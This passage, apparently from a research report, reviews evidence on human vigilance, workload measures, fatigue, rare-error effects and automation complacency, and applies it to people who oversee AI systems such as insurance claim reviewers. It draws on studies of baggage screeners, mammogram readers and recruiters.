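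Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, used 61 electrodes to record EEG from each of 13 students, who pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. In each of two ten-minute runs, the students responded more slowly in the ninth minute than in the first. The researchers therefore labelled the first minute as high vigilance and the ninth as low, and trained a model to distinguish the two minutes using the EEG. The model's vigilance index fell as response times rose, but the correlation was only −0.24, so the two shared about 6% of their variation.

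The second experiment involved ten professional air traffic controllers, who supervised highly automated traffic in a simulator based on real data from Munich airport. In this experiment, the researchers labelled vigilance by elapsed time. They labelled the first five minutes of a 15-minute calibration session as high vigilance, partly because they had asked the controllers two questions during that time, and the last five as low. They then tested the model on two 45-minute scenarios. It classified vigilance with up to 84% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the index fell over time in both scenarios. Using only two electrodes instead of the full set would make the equipment much easier to wear, but it reduced accuracy by 4% to 17%.

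But the 84% is a score for telling early periods from late ones. The controllers may have become less vigilant, or they may have become bored, relaxed or used to the simulator and still been able to spot a conflict between two aircraft. The study reports no detection scores for the controllers, so it doesn't show whether a low index went with missed conflicts.

An eye-tracking experiment used a task closer to the overseer's job. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The display showed altitude, speed, heading and the position of the wing flaps. Whenever the autopilot significantly changed one of these, the volunteer had to approve the change if it went in the same direction, up or down, as the previous one, and reject it otherwise.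 These changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

The researchers divided the session into ten blocks. Over time, the volunteers blinked more often and for longer, which is a common sign of falling alertness. The estimates imply roughly 60% more blinks in the last block than in the first. Yet accuracy stayed at around 90%, and responses did not slow down. Someone relying only on the blink data might therefore have ended the session unnecessarily.

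During a long wait, by contrast, the volunteers moved their eyes less and rested them longer on each point, and they then responded more slowly to the next change. Ficarella and colleagues interpret this as disengagement from the task, which they distinguish from the gradual loss of vigilance. Using eye data from the seconds before each change, they could predict whether the response would be slow or fast with at most 56% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. That is enough to show a real connection but far too low for deciding when an individual overseer needs a break.

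The steady accuracy may also be misleading. Ficarella and colleagues left out the changes to which a volunteer gave no answer, which they report were about a tenth of the total. Failing to respond may be the most serious kind of error for an overseer, and the accuracy figures can't show whether it became more common. The volunteers also had a short break halfway through, which may have restored some of their vigilance.

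### Tests of vigilance

A more direct way to measure vigilance is to see whether people detect less over time. The tester divides a monitoring session into blocks, such as half hours, and calculates the hit rate for each. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

An overseer's hit rate can fall even if they are still as good at recognising errors. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of wrong outputs in the first half hour and 60% in the last, while the false alarm rate drops from 10% to 3%. Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.1 in both periods, but the criterion (c) has risen from about 0.2 to about 0.8, which means the overseer has become less willing to flag outputs as wrong. They may have learned that errors are rare, or grown tired of challenging outputs. A rest break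 might do little about either, so testers need the false alarm rate for each period as well as the hit rate.

Vigilance is hard to measure mainly because it matters most when errors are rare, and rare errors provide little data. If 2% of 200 daily recommendations are wrong, a shift contains four errors, or one per quarter of the shift. To get 50 errors in each quarter, the tester would need to combine 50 shifts or make errors much more common than they are at work, which changes the task. Cases also need to appear in random order, because if complicated ones tend to arrive in the afternoon, the hit rate may drop then even though the overseer is just as alert.

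Every detected event has a response time, so response times can reveal a change in performance sooner. But people can be slow because they are careful. In Ficarella and colleagues' experiment, correct responses took longer than incorrect ones. An overseer who speeds up during a shift may be improving or may have stopped reading.

Brief alertness tests use a separate task instead of the overseer's real work, so the shortage of errors doesn't affect them. The most common is the psychomotor vigilance task, the red-circle test that Sebastiani and colleagues gave their students. The circle appears at random intervals of 1 to 10 seconds, usually for ten minutes, and the person presses a key as fast as possible each time. The main score is the number of lapses, usually defined as responses slower than 500 milliseconds. Testers also count presses when no circle has appeared.

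Despite its name, the task doesn't test vigilance in the sense of detecting rare events over a long period, since a circle appears every few seconds. It also requires no judgement, so someone can do well at it without being able to recognise a wrong output. Taking the test interrupts the overseer's monitoring, and the change of activity may make them more alert. Sebastiani and colleagues add that people who do well on one monitoring task do not necessarily do well on another, so a good result on the red circle task is weak evidence of how someone will perform at an insurer's review desk.

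### Inferring workload from the surroundings

Some workplaces already record the events that make work demanding. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose using such records to estimate workload on submarines, where a technician has to review an AI's warnings about possible cyberattacks along with other duties. They consider electrodes and eye trackers too invasive and fragile for a submarine.

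One proposed warning system for submarines estimates workload from a few rules. Workload is high if the submarine is tracking more than 15 other vessels or objects, medium if it is tracking 5 to 15, and usually low if it is tracking fewer. Three or more manoeuvres in an hour, or travelling at periscope depth, also indicate a high workload. When workload is high, the system would show the technician fewer low-value warnings. It would also estimate the risk of attack separately and use that estimate to show more warnings when outside connections are active, so that a busy crew does not automatically miss serious threats.

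Nobody has tested whether these rules work. Conklin and colleagues say the thresholds still need calibration, and call the link between the surroundings and the quality of human review "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The estimate applies to the whole control room, so an expert and a novice on the same watch would get the same score. It also treats training exercises as low workload, though a difficult drill could keep the crew very busy. A long, quiet watch at depth would count as easy, although monotony can make people less vigilant.

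A hospital or insurer could try something similar with the number of open cases, staff absences or calls waiting. It would first have to show that overseers review less carefully when those numbers are high.

### Why the measures disagree

If all these instruments measured the same thing, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 150 participants who monitored a simulated unmanned ground vehicle and had to detect threats, detect changes or do both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity, blood flow in the brain, oxygen levels in the frontal cortex and eye movements, and asked participants to rate their workload.

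Several measures responded to changes in the task, but not all to the same change. How long people rested their eyes on one point and an index derived from EEG distinguished doing one task from doing two at once. Other measures distinguished threat detection from change detection but were worse at showing that two tasks were harder than one. Each measure was reliable, yet the analysis found no general workload factor behind them all. Changes in each person's heart rate variability and oxygen levels between easy and hard conditions did seem to reflect a common factor, which might be effort. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, an earlier conference paper by Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014), also found several factors, each tied to a single bodily system.

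Workload measures can all respond to demand yet give different results for the same person. Suppose an extra task raises a group's average workload rating by 20 points and its average heart rate by 8 beats a minute. Both measures show that the extra task adds demand, but the people who report the most strain may not be those whose hearts beat fastest. The measures are therefore safer for comparing the average effect of two oversight designs than for deciding whether a particular overseer can cope. Matthews and colleagues urge special caution about judging individuals.

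Other experiments also found weak or inconsistent correlations between self-reported workload and physiological measures. In *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep*, the correlation between NASA-TLX scores and the change in skin conductance during a task was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight* reports that NASA-TLX scores correlated moderately with heart rate variability when the task was easy, and with brain activity at medium difficulty. Neither correlation held at the other levels of difficulty. Both experiments were much smaller than Matthews and colleagues' experiment, so they could have missed modest correlations.

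Even two questionnaires may disagree. Babaei and colleagues compared NASA-TLX with a questionnaire based on multiple resource theory in a typical computer task, and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing or responded to differences that designers care about. Hart, by contrast, concluded from a survey of 550 studies that NASA-TLX is reliably sensitive to important changes in a task. Those studies were not a random sample, and many came from fields such as aviation, where researchers may compare conditions that differ more than two versions of a screen do. An overseer's job is often closer to the kind of computer task that Babaei and colleagues used.

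This disagreement may arise because "workload" is a convenient label for several different things, including time pressure, effort, stress and bodily arousal. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, also led by Matthews, argues that measurement problems only partly explain the disagreement. It suggests that ratings may describe how people see themselves and be only loosely connected to what happens in the brain. It also describes a practical solution, which is to accept a measure if it predicts an outcome that matters, such as the errors an overseer catches, regardless of what it measures.

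### When reported workload and performance move apart

Suppose an insurer raises a reviewer's daily caseload from 100 claims to 150. At first, the reviewer skips breaks and concentrates harder. The hit rate stays at 60%, but the NASA-TLX workload score climbs from 50 to 75. The hit rate alone would not reveal the added strain. Hart gives this as a reason to measure workload as well as performance, since good results may depend on effort that people can't sustain.

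After a month, the reviewer stops trying to open every file. The workload score falls to 40 and the hit rate falls to 20%. A manager who relied on the questionnaire would think the reviewer had adapted well. Babaei and colleagues note that people often change their goals when a task becomes too demanding.

An overseer who watches an automated system run smoothly for hours has almost nothing to do, but may still report a very high workload. Hart attributes such scores to boredom. Giving the overseer fewer screens to watch, the natural response to a high score, might make the boredom worse.

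Poor performance can also raise the reported workload. If two reviewers were equally busy, the one who is told they missed several errors may remember the shift as harder. Testers should therefore collect workload ratings before giving feedback, or the ratings will partly reflect the feedback.

Without feedback, though, people may not notice how badly they are doing. In the joystick experiment, tracking error more than doubled between the easiest and hardest conditions, but participants' ratings of their own performance did not change significantly, even though they could see the symbol drifting away from the target. A reviewer who approves a wrongful refusal has no such visible sign of the error, because the case just looks finished.

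## Do tired overseers miss more errors?

The best-known evidence that people miss more as a watch goes on comes from research prompted by wartime radar. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why Royal Air Force operators were failing to notice German submarines on their screens. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe his laboratory imitation of the radar. For two hours, observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

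Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the drop. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on how well observers were doing could reduce or eliminate it. Urging observers to be especially attentive, as an employer might after staff miss errors, had no effect.

The curve of declining performance over time is an average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it closely. Some people decline early, some late and some hardly at all, so a single time limit will suit most individuals less well than it suits the group as a whole.

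### Why detection might fall

One explanation is that attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which a long watch uses up. Performance should then decline more steeply in harder tasks and recover with rest. Several experiments have found steeper declines in harder tasks, but it is unclear what the resources are. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) points out that the brain's energy use stays remarkably constant whether a person is working or resting, so the decline can't simply be due to the brain running out of energy.

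Another explanation is that watching is too easy, so bored observers start thinking about something else and miss signals. If so, a harder or more varied task should help, and a change of activity might work as well as a rest. Mackworth's telephone call fits this explanation better, since answering the phone interrupts the task but provides little rest. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people performed better when the task was more engaging, and others in which people reported more stray thoughts as the session went on. Both explanations could be right at different levels of demand. In one experiment, performance declined when the mental load was low or high but not when it was intermediate, although a later experiment did not reproduce this pattern.

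The decline could also come from learning. Observers may start out expecting too many signals, perhaps because the practice session contained many, and then report fewer as they discover how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this as a major cause. If learning is the main cause, a break should do little unless it makes people forget what they have learned, and making the task easier wouldn't address the cause. Telling people the true rate at the start should prevent much of the decline, but only because they would report fewer signals from the beginning.

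An employer would need a different remedy for each cause: shorter sessions for exhausted overseers, more varied work for bored ones, and some way to correct the expectations of the rest. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case, and expect several causes to operate at once.

### Worse at recognising errors, or less willing to report them?

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether hit rates fall during a long watch because sensitivity (d′) drops or because the criterion (c) rises. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose but sensitivity did not fall. Jane Mackworth and a colleague used a different task the same year and found that sensitivity did fall.

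In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a remembered standard. For example, noticing that a tone is louder than usual requires remembering the usual loudness, but noticing a tone within a burst of noise does not. Observers became stricter about reporting a signal in both kinds of task, at any speed.

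In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, not only in fast tasks that relied on memory. The average effect size was 0.71, which psychologists would usually call fairly large.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many such declines could be illusions, because observers in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. Suppose an overseer's true d′ stays at 3.0 while the criterion rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the true false alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each period contains only 100 correct outputs, the most likely false alarm count is zero in both. The usual half-item correction turns both zeros into 0.5%. The measured d′ then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, although the overseer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs hasn't changed.

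To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words alone, people became stricter about responding over time but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate agree with critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older research, in which some experiments with many false alarms had still found a fall in sensitivity.

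Lapses of attention can also look like changes in judgment. An overseer might at first catch 80% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of correct ones, but later daydream through a quarter of the cases and accept them all. The two rates would fall to 60% and 7.5%. By the usual formulas, d′ would drop from 2.1 to 1.7 and c would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The overseer would seem less sensitive and more reluctant to reject outputs, even though they judge as well as before whenever they are paying attention.

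McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses of attention by varying how obvious the signals were. Someone with a stricter criterion will still report a very obvious signal, but someone who isn't looking will miss it. They found evidence of all three. When other researchers applied the same method to a large existing dataset, they found that an apparent fall in sensitivity was due to lapses. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured falls in sensitivity are artefacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

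The evidence that people adopt stricter criteria for reporting a signal is more consistent than the evidence that they become less able to recognise one. An overseer who misses more errors late in a shift may still be able to recognise them, so more training in recognising errors might not help.

### Airport screeners and the 20-minute rule

Most of this research took place in laboratories. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reported in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that the medical database Medline listed 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but they found only four that had examined it in real work. Two of the four involved radar operators. One, a brief wartime report, described a decline after 30 minutes in operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes in those looking for aircraft, but didn't give the number of operators. The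 other, a later study, mixed simulated data into the live air traffic that 16 operators were monitoring and found no decline.

The laboratory findings have nevertheless influenced the law. Unlike the AI Act, EU aviation rules set a specific limit on working time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss organisation that studies airport security, quotes the rule that people who X-ray cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes, though they can do another job at the checkpoint. A similar limit for hold baggage applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

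In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) attribute the limit to general research on vigilance rather than research on X-ray images, based on what an airport security expert told them. They tested it over four months at an international airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others kept to about 20. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The airport's software occasionally inserted images of weapons and other threats into the X-rays of passengers' bags, which gave the researchers a known set of targets.

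The two groups caught almost the same share of these threats, 85.5% with the longer limit and 85.7% with the shorter one. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when bags arrived at a slow or average rate but fell when they arrived quickly. The published coefficients imply a drop from about 87% to 81% between a fairly early and a fairly late point in a busy session. The screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on. This looks like a stricter criterion for flagging bags, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because they didn't know which of the searched bags were harmless.

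An earlier study of another airport's records found a similar pattern. According to Buser and colleagues, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) examined sessions of up to 30 minutes and found a decline only among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute. Those screeners' hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of threats they missed more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came after the 20-minute legal limit.

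Buser and colleagues say airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The equal hit rates in their experiment are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired. They worked for 35 minutes on average, and the data from the final minutes came disproportionately from those who felt able to continue. A fixed 40-minute shift would also include people who would have stopped at 25 minutes. The screeners thought about 32 minutes was ideal.

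Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport with a few weak screeners might therefore gain more from finding and training them than from shortening everyone's sessions.

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* compared professional screeners who worked a simulated task for 60 minutes without a break and screeners who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not fall in either group, but those without breaks reported more distress. Breaks may therefore be worth having for the workers' sake, even if they don't improve detection.

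### A million mammograms

The largest test of the vigilance decrement in real work took place in the English breast screening programme. Two specialists, called readers, independently examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If both readers go through the batch in the same order and tire towards the end, the last women get two tired readers. Reversing the order for the second reader would give every woman at least one relatively fresh reader.

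Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea at 46 screening centres with 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch of mammograms to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reversing the order also did not change how often the two readers disagreed.

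This result alone doesn't prove that readers stay equally vigilant. Both readers might become less vigilant but still miss the same difficult cancers, in which case reversing the order would achieve little. Comparing cases by their position in the batch gives stronger evidence. Readers were almost exactly as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, and they raised fewer false alarms, as the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests dropped from 6.4% to 4.6%.

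A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the readers may have finished before a decline could develop. The 2024 follow-up by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore combined batches that a reader had examined with no break of 20 minutes or more between them, into sessions of up to 200 women. The researchers also counted cancers found within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed. They again found no significant fall in detection. From the start of a session to the 200th case, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

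That is strong evidence against a steep drop like Mackworth's, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The researchers estimated that every five further cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998. After 200 cases, the odds would be about 8% lower than at the start, with a margin of error from roughly 21% lower to 3% higher. The original trial's estimate for batches of 40 was more precise and ruled out a fall of much more than 7%.

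Norwegian data suggest a small decline in cancer detection. In a study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, readers found about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than at the start of the session, while false alarms fell by 19%. The Norwegian researchers could not rule out other causes, since radiologists might have put difficult cases aside for later, for example. But the same change in criterion could explain both countries' results. If English readers start by recalling women with even the faintest signs of cancer, becoming a little stricter mostly spares healthy women further tests. Readers who start out stricter will miss more cancers when they raise their threshold.

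Breaks also had an unexpected drawback in the English data. After a pause, readers went back to recalling more women, and they recalled more after long pauses than after short ones, with no detectable gain in cancers found. The researchers recommend letting readers work through as many as 200 cases without interruption if they wish. They did not randomly assign the breaks, but the pattern persisted when they checked whether it came from the order of the cases or from differences between fast and slow readers.

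The trial does not show that tired readers perform as well as rested ones, because the researchers did not measure how tired the readers felt, how long they had been at work that day or what else they had been doing. A reader may have been fresh at the 150th case, or tired at the fifth after a long clinic.

### Medical alerts and automated cars

Clinicians use "alert fatigue" to mean something different, the tendency to ignore warnings from medical software after seeing too many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when they received more of them, especially when many were repeats for the same patient. But the clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over the following months, and the amount of work alone made no clear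 difference.

Those results suggest that clinicians were dismissing alerts they had learned to consider uninformative. Removing repeated alerts might fix that, but rest would not. The acceptance rate is also a poor substitute for a hit rate, because clinicians are sometimes right to dismiss an alert, such as a warning they have already dealt with.

Partly automated driving is closer to Mackworth's radar. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch for situations the car can't handle. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one such vehicle in which drivers had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. The review lists 21 experiments, each with 10 to 184 participants and drives of up to an hour. Researchers commonly found that drivers responded more slowly to emergencies as the drive went on, and more slowly than people driving manually.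 Drivers also reported feeling less engaged and letting their minds wander more.

All but two of these experiments used driving simulators, where nobody risks a real crash. Nine included only one emergency per participant. This is realistic because a second emergency would be less of a surprise, but researchers then can't measure whether the same driver gets slower from one emergency to the next. They have to compare drivers who faced the emergency early with drivers who faced it late, or automated driving with manual driving. They also can't tell from one slow response whether the driver was drowsy, daydreaming or relying on the car to handle the emergency.

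The drivers often rated their workload as low on the NASA-TLX after drives that had made them less vigilant. These drivers had too little to do, so an employer who used that questionnaire to look for overworked overseers would miss this kind of problem.

### Rare errors are easier to miss, even for rested people

People catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. Between 2% and 36% of the rows had a larger disc, depending on the group. Groups that saw larger discs more often caught a greater share of them, but also more often reported one when there was none.

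People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain it with a model in which a person searches an image part by part, decides whether each part looks suspicious, and eventually gives up. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and require stronger evidence, although they are no worse at telling a suspicious spot from a harmless one. Both changes are reasonable when nearly every search finds nothing, but they lead to more misses.

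The effect of rare errors differs from fatigue in its cause and remedy. A rested overseer who knows that only 1% of outputs are wrong can show it from the first case of the day, and taking a break doesn't change the error rate. Making errors more common should raise the hit rate, but it wouldn't relieve fatigue. To distinguish the two, a tester could compare different error rates at the same point in overseers' shifts, and separately compare early and late periods with the same error rate.

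A new overseer may need a few hours to discover how rarely the system is wrong, and their hit rate will fall during that time just as it would if they were tiring. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the same process explains why the mammogram readers searched faster and became stricter as each session went on.

Low prevalence also makes the usual measure of sensitivity less reliable. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, argue that d′ is less suitable for baggage screening than a related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows the two bell curves to have different widths. Threats vary more than harmless bags, from an obvious gun to a disguised explosive, so their curve is wider. If the curve for harmless bags is 0.6 times as wide as the curve for threats, the ratio they recommend, a screener who catches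 84% of threats and rejects 16% of harmless bags is as good at telling them apart as one who catches 64% and rejects 2%. But d′ is 2.0 for the first screener and 2.4 for the second. A screener who only became less willing to reject bags would therefore appear to have become more skilled, and the same distortion could hide a real loss of sensitivity late in a shift.

If 20% of the outputs in a test are wrong but only 2% are wrong at work, the test is likely to overestimate the share of errors the overseer would catch at work. The tester would have to use a realistic error rate, which requires far more cases, or measure how much the share caught changes with the error rate.

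### Which jobs make a decline likely

Researchers have reached contradictory conclusions about how long people can safely work without a break. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* suggests that differences in the work itself may be one reason. The table lists features that the experiments and field studies link to a decline over time.

| Feature | Decline more likely | Decline less likely |
|---|---|---|
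| Evidence of the error | Disappears within seconds | Stays on the screen until the overseer decides |
| Pace | Set by a machine or a queue | Set by the overseer |
| Comparison | With a standard the overseer must remember | Between things the overseer can see together |
| Activity | Long periods with nothing to do, or a rapid stream of cases | Regular decisions at a manageable rate |
| Breaks | None, or only at fixed times | Available when the overseer wants one |
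| Feedback | None | Prompt information about hits and misses |

How long the evidence stays visible may be especially important. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Someone whose attention lapses for five seconds will miss a double jump of Mackworth's clock hand during that time, but can look at a mammogram again. This helps explain why mammogram readers did so much better than the laboratory research would predict. They were also accredited specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year, could take as long as they needed over each one, and knew that a mistake could be fatal.

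The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further, arguing that the decline is largely a product of experiments that force people to watch something dull. Motivation and control over the task seem to help. But the decline among busy airport screeners occurred in real work, and they too had time to look again, with up to 20 seconds for each bag. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite evidence of declines in surveillance and military monitoring.

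Lack of sleep can make any of these jobs harder. According to Klein and Feltmate, losing about four hours of sleep has moderate to large effects on performance in the psychomotor vigilance task, the red-circle test. Such a simple test can't measure how many more wrong AI outputs a sleepy person would accept. But Hemmerich and colleagues report that sleep loss also makes performance decline faster during a watch, particularly when the task is demanding. Limits on continuous screening would not protect against the effects of sleep loss, because an overseer can already be exhausted on arrival.

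An insurance reviewer who can spend as long as needed on each file and pause at will has a job more like reading mammograms than watching radar. A daily quota can change that, even if the software stays the same. A reviewer who must finish 200 cases before going home has to keep up with the queue, and is then most like the airport screeners on a busy morning, who worked faster as the session went on and caught fewer threats.

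## How does overseeing an AI system differ from other monitoring work?

Radar operators, baggage screeners and mammogram readers look at raw evidence and decide for themselves whether it shows anything worrying. The overseer of an AI system usually gets an answer along with the evidence. That answer is usually right, so checking it can feel like a waste of time, and an overseer who does check already knows what the AI concluded. So even an overseer who is well rested and alert all day can approve wrong outputs.

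### Relying on a system that seems to work

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system too little because one assumes it is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some people, the share it missed stayed the same, at either a high or a low level. For others, the share switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

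After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the malfunctions that the automated routine missed if its reliability was constant than if it varied. The vigilance decrement can't explain this difference, because both groups had spent the same time on the same tasks. The constant group also wasn't limited to people with excellent automation. Even a mediocre system may give people little reason to keep checking it if its reliability never changes.

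When the participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently recognise a malfunction, but steering and managing fuel also took their attention. A test of oversight that gives people no other work could therefore make them look more careful than they are in their normal jobs.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

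Warnings may reduce people's tendency to adopt an AI's bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people classified samples with advice from a biased AI, and those told that it could make mistakes took on less of its bias. Afterwards, 93% of those who were warned and 82% of those who weren't said they had noticed errors, so noticing some errors was not enough to prevent the bias. People who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so an employer who surveyed staff about such a tool might get the highest ratings from those who had missed the most errors.

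### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Complacency can be a reasonable response to a good system. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) uses a simple model in which an overseer can either follow the AI without effort or put in effort to find the right answer. Suppose the overseer values the effort saved by not checking at a tenth of the value of a correct decision. The overseer will then check only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that all cases look equally doubtful. If the AI is wrong in 12% of cases, the overseer checks every case and corrects every error. If a better AI is wrong in 8% of cases, the overseer checks none of them, so 8% of the final decisions are wrong.

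To test this idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging candidates solely on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included maths scores, so every decision had a known right answer. One group worked without AI. The others had AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and knew which kind they had. Everyone practised on 12 applications with feedback, then assessed 32 without it. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

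Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI, and clicked on more of the details. They also scored significantly higher on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. But their share of correct decisions was not significantly different. In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the published results that recruiters made the correct decision 75.4% of the time with the worse AI, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% with none.

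The better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so recruiters using it lost about 11 points by disagreeing with it. At those accuracies, they must have rejected at least 12% of its correct recommendations. "Falling asleep" is an odd description of that, since accepting every recommendation would have produced a higher score. Recruiters using the worse AI gained about as much from justified objections as they lost from unjustified ones.

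The model also assumes that an overseer who tries will find the right answer. The recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help, so even a hard-working one was unlikely to improve on an AI that was right 85% of the time. More experienced recruiters, who were more willing to disagree with the AI, did better than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was right 75% of the time, but worse when it was more accurate.

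Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the result only just reached statistical significance. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so recruiters may have responded to the wording. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. Those findings fit complacency better than fatigue, because recruiters sped up in the second half of the 32 applications but their accuracy barely changed.

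Some overseers rely too little on AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A manager who blamed every failure on too much trust and encouraged these radiologists to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse.

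### Seeing the AI's answer first

An overseer can also examine a case carefully but end up too close to the answer they saw first, which psychologists call anchoring. The Greek teachers in the marking experiment by Goulas and colleagues did this even though they had a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Each teacher reviewed only one piece of work with a suggested mark, so a long run of cases could not have worn them out.

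When the work deserved 8 out of 10 and the suggested mark was 5, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. The difference between the two is 22% in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have been an error of 3 points, so on average the teachers corrected only about half of it. Some of the remaining error may reflect strict marking rather than the suggestion, but the study can't separate the two because no teachers marked the same work without a suggestion.

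Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to a harsh AI because harshness makes it seem competent. The evidence is indirect. The teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own mark, and they considered the AI less able than the human colleague whether the suggested mark was harsh or generous, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology seemed to defer most to the harsh AI, although the differences between groups were uncertain. An organisation might easily pick such people as overseers.

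One remedy for anchoring is to have overseers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their trial with heart recordings. They randomly chose 24 of the 48 participants to see the AI's classification first. The other 24 listened to each recording, classified it as normal or abnormal, and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer and deciding whether to change their own. All participants worked through 40 recordings at their own pace and could replay them.

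The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But they had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell in steps from 90% in the first block to zero in the fourth. In the fourth block, they gave a further clue that the system was malfunctioning by showing a visual display from a different recording than the one playing.

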